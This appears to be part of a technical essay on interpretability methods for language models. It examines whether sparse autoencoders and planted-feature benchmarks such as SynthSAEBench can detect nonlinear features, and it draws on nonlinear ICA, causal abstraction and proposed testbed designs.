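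These results are evidence against the view that sparse autoencoders produce a new set of features at every size, but they are weaker evidence that activations consist only of linear features. The theory predicts only that "many" features will persist, and rarity could explain the 30% or so that do not. A model with many linear features and some nonlinear ones could produce the same results. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they depend strongly on the data. Training a sparse autoencoder on a planted mixture of straight and curved features would show how much persistence to expect when the postulate is false.

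Peng and colleagues argue that linear features can produce the observed curves if they fire in correlated patterns, and they found small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours. This fits the finding that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate directions than a continuous circle. But a large enough dictionary can cover any curve with latents, so finding such a group does not show that the network itself uses those directions. The results so far concern only the output vectors of two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual streams of language models as the next place to test their predictions.

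### Why counterexamples give no rate

These results don't show how many of a language model's features are nonlinear. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of the features, or at least a fair sample, and they have neither. They chose weekdays, numbers and line lengths because they expected to find structure there, and sentiment and truthfulness partly because finding a direction for them would be useful.

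The choice of examples can matter a great deal, as shown by an old result about word embeddings that Lee and colleagues recount. Adding and subtracting word vectors from the GloVe model solved 75% of the analogies in one test, such as "man is to king as woman is to what", but less than 30% in a larger and more varied set. The embeddings had the same kind of linear structure in both tests, but the first test contained more of the relations captured by that structure.

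The choice of tools adds a second bias. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all return directions, so any features they find are linear, and a failed search often finds nothing. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who never try a nonlinear alternative cannot rule out that it would have worked better. Failures are also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering was much less reliable for some of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat than for others, and attributed the difference to how poorly a single direction approximates the less reliable ones. But a single direction could also poorly approximate a behaviour that combines several ordinary linear features. The 36 behaviours were not a random sample either, since earlier work had already found that steering succeeded on some of them and failed on others.

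Even with a fair sample, one would still have to choose a unit. One could count features, measure their share of the variation in activations, or measure how much the output depends on them. For example, the interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured for nouns and verbs was a small share of the total variation but larger than the effect of word class itself. A count of features could include that interaction once, once for each of the 78 words, or not at all if each use of a word counts as a separate feature.

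## What a linear, additive testbed cannot test

Unlike a language model, a planted-feature testbed comes with a complete list of its features. But in the standard testbeds every feature is a direction, which limits what a good or bad score can mean.

### What planted features have revealed

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench, each with 4,096 latents, of which between 15 and 45 were active on average. The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974. Some gap is unsurprising because autoencoders never see the labels, but the probes' success shows that the information was available in linear form.

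The Matryoshka design had the highest F1 and MCC but poor explained variance. Its first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as do the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. The matching pursuit design reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on F1 and MCC. It computes its latents one at a time rather than all at once. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the best fit for the remainder, and so on.

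To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. Feature directions overlap more in smaller spaces. There, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less, but its F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that matching pursuit uses the overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the features. They could not have shown this with a language model, where it is not possible to measure F1 against the true features or to vary the overlap alone.

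*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a smaller and more crowded testbed, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. A direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The autoencoders were set up to match the testbed, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every sample, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers suspect that TopK's stricter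 rule reduces the number of ways to reconstruct well with the wrong directions during training.

When feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models, the same three designs recovered 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right directions, even when such directions exist.

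### When a failure carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, because a design that fails on linear features has little chance of working on a language model, whose features may not be linear. *Sanity Checks* reasons the same way about its simplifying assumption that features fire independently. Three of four designs fail even without correlations, so the paper expects that a more realistic setting would only make the task harder.

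This reasoning holds only if the testbed is easier than the language model in every respect that matters, and linearity is just one of them. In a later post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin writes that he and his colleague deliberately made SynthSAEBench difficult, although their paper describes it as a best case for sparse autoencoders. Both descriptions are fair, because the benchmark's features are ideal in being linear, but the hierarchy, correlations and overlap among them make it hard.

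SynthSAEBench may be harder than a large language model in one way, because its directions share only 768 dimensions and so overlap more. The paper estimates that ten trillion random directions in a space of 6,000 or more dimensions would have an average cosine similarity below 0.1 with their nearest neighbours. A design that fails on SynthSAEBench because of overlap could do better in a bigger model, at least on features that are directions.

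*Sanity Checks* also shows that more realism can make recovery easier. Unequal frequencies are more realistic than equal ones, and they raised recovery from almost nothing to 7–9% for three of the four designs, though they lowered it for the fourth, TopK.

A failure in the testbed carries over to language models when its cause is present there too. Suppose two features at right angles always fire together with equal strength, and an autoencoder has only one latent for them. The direction with the smallest squared error lies halfway between the two and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Autoencoders for language models also minimise squared error, and they probably also have fewer latents than there are features, so their training also favours mixing features. Curved features elsewhere in the activation would not change this.

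The result for matching pursuit is harder to generalize from the testbed. Its advantage in reconstruction grew with overlap, so the effect should shrink in larger spaces. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that matching pursuit autoencoders trained on language models have also reconstructed well and scored poorly on other measures. The evidence for this pattern in language models comes from those results, and the testbed suggests a possible explanation.

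A pass on a linear testbed rules out only one reason a method might fail. Chanin's post describes how he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run experiments in a loop to raise scores on SynthSAEBench, with occasional suggestions from him. Within about two days, Claude had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the logistic regression probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from different changes, including dropping latents whose removal would hardly affect the reconstruction.

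One of Claude's most original changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate over a few steps, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. On language models, this encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked on the benchmark. At gentler settings, Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He suspects that some of the benchmark gains come from tuning to this one synthetic model. If success on the benchmark doesn't reliably carry over even when the goal is to find linear features in a language model, it is no evidence about other kinds of features. SynthSAEBench doesn't penalize a method for assuming that every feature is a direction, because every feature in the benchmark is one.

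### Where the bottleneck lies

People often suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail on language models because the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that "the bottleneck is in the SAE architectures and training dynamics themselves", not in the hypothesis. Their evidence supports the first half of this claim for planted data, as do three other results. TopK recovered nearly every feature from the same kind of data on which BatchTopK recovered three, so the features were recoverable. Claude's changes closed the F1 gap without changing the data. When Chanin trained a decoder on the true feature strengths, which removes all encoder error, its MCC was still only about 0.87. A dictionary of the 4,096 planted directions would score 1.0, so the training objective must be moving the decoder away from them.

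The second half of the claim doesn't follow. SynthSAEBench's generator makes the linear representation hypothesis true, so nonlinearity cannot cause failures there. Finding other causes in the testbed shows that sparse autoencoders can fail without nonlinearity, but nonlinearity could also contribute to failures in language models. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to compare the same score on the testbed and the language model and attribute the difference to causes missing from the testbed, but nobody can compute F1 or MCC for a language model.

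Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real models because the benchmark reproduces what researchers have seen on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka autoencoders have good latents despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but have poor latents. Single latents make worse classifiers than logistic regression. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders perform about equally well.

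The matches make the benchmark more credible for comparing designs. They are weaker evidence that language models are linear, because a nonlinear model could produce some of the same results. For example, a curved feature can produce the gap between latents and logistic regression. Suppose a model stores hue on a circle, and an autoencoder covers the circle with eight latents, each firing on its own eighth. If three neighbouring eighths count as "warm colour", the best single latent has perfect precision but fires on only a third of the warm colours, so its F1 is 0.5. A linear probe on the activations classifies every case correctly, because one straight cut separates those three eighths from the rest of the circle.

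Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features also explain other known problems. Autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different latents, as one would expect if a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Steering with a single latent tends to be ineffective or brittle, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic descriptions of latents can be poor, perhaps because a latent that covers one stretch of a curve makes sense only alongside its neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues do not test these explanations against linear ones, and their list of problems differs from SynthSAEBench's. So neither explanation has yet been tested on the other's evidence, and a good match between planted and real results does not show which is right.

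### Scoring a magnitude code

The toy onion code scales each token's vector according to its position, so it stores the sequence a, b, a as 1.16a + 0.4b. Because this is a weighted sum of two fixed vectors, the standard metrics apply to it directly.

This example uses all eight sequences of length three that consist of a and b, whose vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The sparse autoencoder has two latents, whose directions are exactly a and b. The table gives its scores with two answer keys. The first lists two features, "a is in the sequence" and "b is in the sequence", and the second lists six, one for each token at each position. Uniqueness, another of SynthSAEBench's scores, is the number of distinct planted features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

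| Score | Key lists tokens | Key lists tokens by position |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The dictionary is perfect by the first key. It rebuilds every activation exactly, its directions are the planted ones, and each latent fires exactly when its token is present. But both latents fire for all six of the eight sequences that contain both tokens, whatever the order. We can therefore learn almost nothing from which latents fire about the order of the tokens, which the network has to reproduce.

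MCC stays at 1.00 with the second key because "a in first place", "a in second place" and "a in third place" all have direction a. The latent with that direction matches any of them perfectly, and the average excludes the other two. Adding more latents with the same two directions would not lower the score either.

F1 does fall here. The latent for a fires in seven sequences, and a is in first place in four of them, so its precision is 4/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.73. F1 is the same for second and third place, so it does not show which position the latent represents. It falls only because the ground-truth labels include position, and a researcher who did not suspect a magnitude code would have no reason to include it.

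The latents' strengths still encode the order, as they must if the reconstruction is exact. But researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires, so they would conclude that the first latent detects the token a. That would be correct, and the scores would give them no reason to look further.

### Questions that linear data leaves open

A linear testbed contains no nonlinear features, so it cannot measure how often a method misses them. The usual scores are also poorly suited to counting missed features of any kind. The artificial "oracle" for SynthSAEBench has perfect F1 and MCC although it misses three quarters of the features, because a feature without a latent affects neither score. The recovery rate in *Sanity Checks* does count every planted feature, but those features are all directions too.

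A linear, additive testbed also cannot show whether a method reports separate directions where the network has a curve. When several latents each cover part of a circle, each one fires on a sensible range of inputs and looks like a feature in its own right. In a linear testbed, a latent with a clean direction and clean firing has usually found a planted feature, so a researcher who learned to read latents there could mistake eight arcs of one circle in a language model for eight features. The same researcher could also wrongly dismiss a latent that lies between several directions. On SynthSAEBench, such a latent has mixed up planted features, but in a language model it might correctly mark a point on a curve.

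PolySAE adds products of latents to its decoder to represent interactions, meaning what a combination of features contributes beyond their sum. With parent scaling switched off, features in SynthSAEBench combine only by addition, so the correct value for every interaction is zero. The benchmark could usefully test whether PolySAE learns interactions that aren't there, for instance because two features often fire together, but a decoder that couldn't represent interactions at all would pass that test perfectly.

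The ranking of methods might also change if the features were stored differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied only the coefficients in the linear formula, and even then the ranking was not fully stable. When they greatly increased the spread of feature strengths, the oldest and simplest design, which penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, had the highest MCC, and they could not explain why. Matryoshka led on both MCC and F1 in their other variations, including deeper hierarchies and stronger correlations.

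A change in the formula could affect rankings more, because it changes what an encoder has to do. From the matching pursuit result, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders easily overfit, which may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. That is reasonable for features that a linear probe can read with an F1 of 0.974. In the small recurrent networks, however, linear probes failed, and the successful probe found the largest token, subtracted it and looked again. Matching pursuit works in much the same way, but unmodified it would not decode the onion, because it would remove all of 1.16a at once and lose track of the two occurrences of a. An encoder that can decode the onion has to be more expressive than a linear one, and a linear testbed gives researchers no reason to build it. Claude's encoder, which also works in steps, helped with up to three steps and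 overfitted with more, which suggests that the warning about expressive encoders is too broad even for linear data.

The last of these questions is whether high explained variance means that a dictionary is complete. Planted data has already shown that it doesn't for linear features, but such data cannot provide a threshold for a language model above which nothing important is missing. In SynthSAEBench, all features have similar average strengths when they fire, so a feature that accounts for little variance is usually rare. In an onion code, a token can account for very little variance and still be present in every sample. With a factor of 0.4, nine random tokens and vectors of equal length, the ninth token contributes less than a millionth of the total variance. A dictionary could lose that token and still have an explained variance above 0.999999, yet a network working from the reconstruction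 would get nearly every nine-token sequence wrong.

Curved features show another way that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without making them easy to understand. Bhalla and colleagues found the dilution in Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. The reconstruction preserved the geometry, but no small group of latents contained it.

### How the assumption reaches other metrics

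A researcher who never uses planted data can still depend on its assumptions, because others use it to decide which metrics to trust on language models. Those metrics need checking. *Sanity Checks* also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at random values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so learning could supply at most 36% of its squared length. Such baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. Because the scores are so close, they can't be used to establish that an autoencoder has learned the model's features.

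*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* therefore uses SynthSAEBench as a reference to judge the metrics. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on it, added three damaged ones and the oracle, and scored them all with planted versions of three metrics. He then checked whether each metric ranked the autoencoders in the same order as MCC or F1, and would have accepted agreement with either.

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for one class and checks whether classifiers for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes latents associated with a misleading cue and measures how much less a biased classifier relies on that cue. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

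| Metric | Latents used or removed | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does well, but TPP is unrelated to MCC at its usual setting, and SCR turns negative when it removes many latents. Even at its usual setting of 10, SCR scored the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR at all. This advice rests on more than the linear formula, because both metrics also had problems on Gemma-2-2B, where their scores could fall as training continued.

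The favourable verdict on sparse probing depends more heavily on the planted data. Tests on Gemma-2-2B can show that a metric gives repeatable scores and distinguishes between autoencoders, but only the planted data shows whether it tracks the true features. Chanin defines quality as how well latent directions align with meaningful features, so the standard of correctness assumes one direction per feature. His "combinations" keep this assumption, because they are labels such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both firing", and the activation is still the sum of the two features' contributions. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the results hold for other kinds of ground truth.

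Metrics that work on a linear testbed might not work when features are curved. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of SynthSAEBench, two of which changed only how often features fire. Chanin tested each variant with a single random seed, so some of this variation is noise. Still, if a metric's validity can depend on firing rates, it could well depend on whether features are curved. This check did not cover two other metrics in the suite, because automatic interpretation needs real text and the causal editing test needs a real language model.

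A metric that tracks quality on linear data could favour the wrong autoencoder on other data. Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. One autoencoder gives each day its own latent. Another reconstructs the whole circle from three latents 120° apart, the first of which points at Monday. If the network uses the circle as a whole, the second autoencoder is arguably the better description, because it needs fewer latents. But sparse probing with one latent, on a test where half the examples are Mondays, detects Monday with 100% accuracy for the first autoencoder and 83% for the second. The second scores lower because the latent that points at Monday fires slightly more strongly for Tuesday and Sunday than for Monday. A classifier that can use all three latents detects Monday perfectly, so the 17-point gap depends on how many latents the metric allows.

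## What a testbed with nonlinear features would need

A program can easily generate activations with nonlinear features by bending, scaling or multiplying vectors, but it is hard to decide what a method should be able to recover from them. When features are straight directions with sparse strengths, the activations can determine them almost uniquely, as Peng and colleagues proved under their conditions. If features can take any form, the activations no longer determine them almost uniquely.

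### Why independence is not enough

The oldest results on this problem come from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. The original signals, called sources, are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer.

Linear mixtures of independent sources are identifiable, up to the order and scale of the sources, if at most one source is normally distributed. The reason, given in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), is that two weighted sums of independent sources can be independent of each other only if every source that appears in both is normal. A linear map whose outputs are independent must therefore have separated the sources.

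Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence doesn't identify the sources when the mixing can be nonlinear. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the construction behind the proof, which is named after Darmois. For two continuous measurements x₁ and x₂, it works as follows:

1. Replace x₁ with its rank y₁, the share of samples whose first measurement is smaller. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
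2. Among samples with the same x₁, replace x₂ with its rank y₂ within that group.
3. In every group, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing y₁ therefore gives no information about y₂, so the two are independent.
4. Both steps can be undone, so y₁ and y₂ together contain everything the measurements did.

The resulting two variables are independent however the sources were mixed, even if the sources themselves were not independent. Starting with x₂ instead gives another independent pair, and rotating the measurements first gives infinitely many more.

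For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources spread evenly between 0 and 1, with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The sources (0.2, 0.6) give y = (0.32, 0.75), and the sources (0.6, 0.2) give y = (0.32, 0.25). y₁ is the same in both cases because it depends only on the sum of the sources. This mixture is linear, so linear ICA would recover s₁ and s₂. The ambiguity arises only because the method is allowed to use nonlinear maps.

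A researcher who planted s₁ and s₂ would mark y₁ and y₂ as wrong, even though they satisfy every assumption the method was given, so knowing the planted features doesn't make a test fair. Language model features are correlated and probably outnumber the dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But dropping the independence assumption removes a constraint, which by itself can only make the features harder to identify.

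Uniqueness requires further assumptions, and researchers have tried several kinds:

- **Side information.** The sources' distribution changes with something the researcher can observe, such as the time of recording. Contrastive methods use this by training a network to distinguish true pairs of measurement and side information from shuffled ones. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports successes for such methods in audio separation and the analysis of neural signals.
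- **Structure within each source.** Neighbouring values in time or space depend on one another. *Identifiable Feature Learning for Spatial Data with Nonlinear ICA* (2023), which calls the basic nonlinear model "catastrophically unidentifiable", takes this approach.
- **Limits on the mixing.** If the mixing preserves angles, two sources can be recovered up to a rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that results of this kind remained scarce for two decades, and proves new ones based on sparsity.

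A testbed has to build one of these assumptions into its data and let the method use it. Its results apply to language models only to the extent that the assumption holds for them. Text offers possible side information, such as the document a sentence comes from, but it is an open question whether this changes the features' distribution in the right way.

### Any network, any algorithm

Later layers use the activations, so a researcher might hope to reject a spurious description by changing one of its variables and checking the output. Causal abstraction formalises this test and generalises the subspace swaps in recurrent networks. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and an alignment map that translates activations one to one into new coordinates and assigns some of these to each variable. The researcher then replaces one variable's coordinates with those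 from another run and translates the result back into activations. The output should match the algorithm's prediction, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which it does.

The alignment map is usually a rotation, as it was in those swaps, but a nonlinear map can make a network appear to contain variables that it never computes separately. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit that checks whether two inputs are equal (L), whether two others are equal (R), and whether L and R agree (the answer, A). Suppose a system stores only L and A. R is true exactly when L and A agree, so a one-to-one map can turn (L, A) into (L, R). Changing R in this pair and mapping back to (L, A) gives the correct new answer every time.

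Both descriptions are exact, so we cannot use interventions to choose between them. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps this problem is almost universal. Any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five conditions:

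1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table, translating each ordinary activation into coordinates that each identify the entire input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Copying a coordinate from one run to another then creates a combination that never occurs normally and that contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. Since the combination is new, the map can translate it back into any unused activation, and the proof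 uses one that produces this answer, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

The conditions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some output layers can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

### How much of this happens in practice

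The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using invertible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. Their first task resembles the circuit above, but each input is a list of four numbers. On a small trained network, rotations matched the expected algorithms well in early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithms almost perfectly in every layer. On an untrained network, they also reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

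For one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers into a variable, no type of map did much better than guessing. The nonlinear map reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when it had 1,000 examples, but at most 55% when it had 1,280,000. A real map can therefore memorise a small table like the one in the proof, but its limited size prevents it from memorising a large one.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each text, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly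 in step with the model's performance.

These maps had passed a test on new sentences, but those sentences used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where rotations also did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which testing on new sentences alone had not done.

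Choosing between two algorithms in a trained network is harder. The researchers trained small networks to run a known algorithm, either "(p and q) or (q and r)" or "q and (p or r)". The two always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. In the layer where training had placed the variables, rotations matched each network to its true algorithm perfectly, but to the rival only about 75% of the time in one network and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The test inputs were fresh random numbers, so testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a false match.

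Rotations can miss a nonlinear code, while unrestricted maps find almost any variable a researcher proposes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a kind of map between these extremes. The experiment on known algorithms doesn't show that rotations are the right choice, because training had assigned each variable its own set of neurons, which suits a rotation.

Even a linear map can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything later. Suppose an activation has two entries, gender (−3 for "man", 3 for "woman") and number (−1 for singular, positive for plural), so that "man" is (−3, −1) and "woman" is (3, −1). Replacing the component of "man" along (1, 1) with that of "woman" gives (0, 2), which changes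 the verb from "is" to "are". The model then wrongly appears to choose its verbs by gender. The paper calls such a false match a parasite feature, and reports finding them with linear maps in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Scores that do not need a direction

Cosine similarity cannot score a circle, because a circle has no single direction to compare. It also cannot score the positions in a magnitude code. Three other kinds of score are available, but each can mislead.

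The closest substitute is to measure how well the feature's value is recovered. For each planted feature, the researcher finds the learned variable that predicts it best, allowing any one-to-one relabelling, and measures accuracy on new samples. Relabelling is necessary because independent sources remain independent after each is stretched or bent separately, so the data do not determine their scales. In the example with s₁ and s₂, y₁ and y₂ would explain 50% and 44% of the variation in their matched sources, so a low score can reflect an ambiguous test instead of a poor method.

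High scores can also mislead. If the score allows any relabelling, a direction that distinguishes all seven weekdays but puts them in the wrong order gets full marks. For ordered or cyclic features, the score should allow only relabellings that keep neighbours together. If the score can combine many learned variables, a method can score well by returning the raw activation unchanged, because the scoring step then does the decoding. Each planted feature should therefore match one variable or one small group, which should predict little about unrelated features.

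Intervention success measures whether the network uses a feature, as well as whether the feature is present. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to explore which maps to allow, which favours testing on held-out cases. The experiment with new names supports this, but held-out cases would not necessarily expose a parasite feature. If the gender direction also separates nouns that the map has never seen, the false match will extend to them. An intervention can also succeed without showing which code the network uses, as the onion intervention did in large recurrent networks that had separate subspaces for each position.

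A testbed can penalise complex decoders to discourage maps that compute the feature themselves instead of reading it from the representation. One possible measure of complexity is the degree of the polynomial probes that Lee and Kondor singled out. The number of coefficients rises steeply with degree, and a full polynomial of degree 3 on 768 entries has 76 million.

This scale gives strange results for the onion code. With two possible tokens, a polynomial has to change sign wherever the correct answer changes along the line of states. That requires degree 1 for the first token, 3 for the second, 7 for the third and 511 for the ninth. A decoder that subtracts one token at a time needs only nine steps. The same code is therefore extremely hard or fairly easy to decode depending on which operations the researcher counts, and the operations that are easy for a network may be different.

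A testbed should therefore report all three scores. The recovered value shows whether the information is present, the intervention shows whether changing it has the right effect, and the third score shows how much the decoder had to contribute.

### Planted codes and learned codes

Planting a code in synthetic activations gives researchers full control. The benchmarks of planted circles, spheres and other shapes work this way, and they let researchers change the code while keeping firing rates and overlap the same. But researchers can plant only codes they have thought of, and a trained network may use none of them. It is also easy to design a method around the planted shapes. A method built to find circles should do well on circles, but this is weak evidence that it can find an unfamiliar code.

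Synthetic activations also have no later layers, so they cannot test whether a method correctly identifies which features are used. A researcher could fix this by adding a small network that computes an output from half of the planted features and ignores the others. A method would then fail the test if it reported an ignored feature as a cause of the output.

When a small network is trained on a task with known variables, it learns its own code and later layers that use it. The recurrent networks that repeat sequences are an example. But knowing the task's variables doesn't show how the network stores them, or whether it computes them at all. A network trained on the equality task could store L and A and never compute R separately. Researchers must discover the code before they can use it as an answer key, and their methods for discovering it may share the weaknesses of the methods under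 test. For the onion code, several experiments give consistent evidence, but the details are still approximate.

One possible compromise is to adapt the method Sutter and colleagues used to train networks to run a known algorithm. During training, they copied the values of chosen neurons from one input to another and rewarded the network for giving the algorithm's answer. This fixed both the variables and their location. To plant a nonlinear code, one could apply a chosen invertible nonlinear map before copying and undo it afterwards. The network would have to learn to use that code, and the researcher would know the map. The code would still be imposed, and the network might learn it poorly or not at all. But this design would combine a known answer with real later computation, which neither of the other designs does.

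### One test for each assumption

A testbed can drop each of the four assumptions behind the linear formula separately. Every test needs a linear control with the same features, firing rates and total variance, so that only the encoding differs. On the control, a good method must do as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder and report no nonlinear structure.

To test the assumption that each feature has a fixed direction, a testbed could plant 100 features and a context that is either on or off. When the context is on, the same 60° rotation is applied to every feature's direction. During training, 20 of the features appear only with the context off. A method that lists fixed directions can learn two for each of the other 80 features, but it has no entries for the rotated directions of these 20. A method that has learned the rotation can read them without further training. In the control,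 the context has its own direction and rotates nothing, so each feature should keep a single entry.

To test the assumption that each feature has one dimension, a testbed would plant a circle whose angle is the feature's value and whose radius is its strength, and leave a 30° gap out of the training data. The method should place new points from the gap in the right order between their neighbours. In a control with two ordinary features of independent strengths in the same plane, the method should report two lines. Their strengths must not be normally distributed with equal spread, because the cloud of points would then look the same from every angle and no method could find the lines. A second control with seven separate spokes would expose methods that draw a ring through any points arranged in a circle, which is a real danger given the dispute over weekdays.

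To test additivity, the testbed would give two features an interaction term whose length is the product of their strengths. The method would train on the strengths (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), where the term has lengths 1, 2 and 2, and be tested on (2, 2). A rule that adds the effects of the two strengths predicts a length of 3, but the correct length is 4. If the method must predict the activation from the two original strengths alone, this test can distinguish the product from a third linear feature whose strength the method has to read from each activation. In the control, the two features fire together just as often but don't interact, so the method should report an interaction term of zero.

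**Linear readout.** The testbed would store sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 30 in an onion code, with scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The method must recover whole sequences that were absent from training, and replacing one token must leave the other two unchanged. The control gives each of the 90 combinations of token and position its own direction in 128 dimensions, enough for all 90 to be at right angles. A linear decoder should be enough for the control but not for the onion code. A method that uses the same nonlinear decoder for both has recovered the tokens without identifying how either code stores them.
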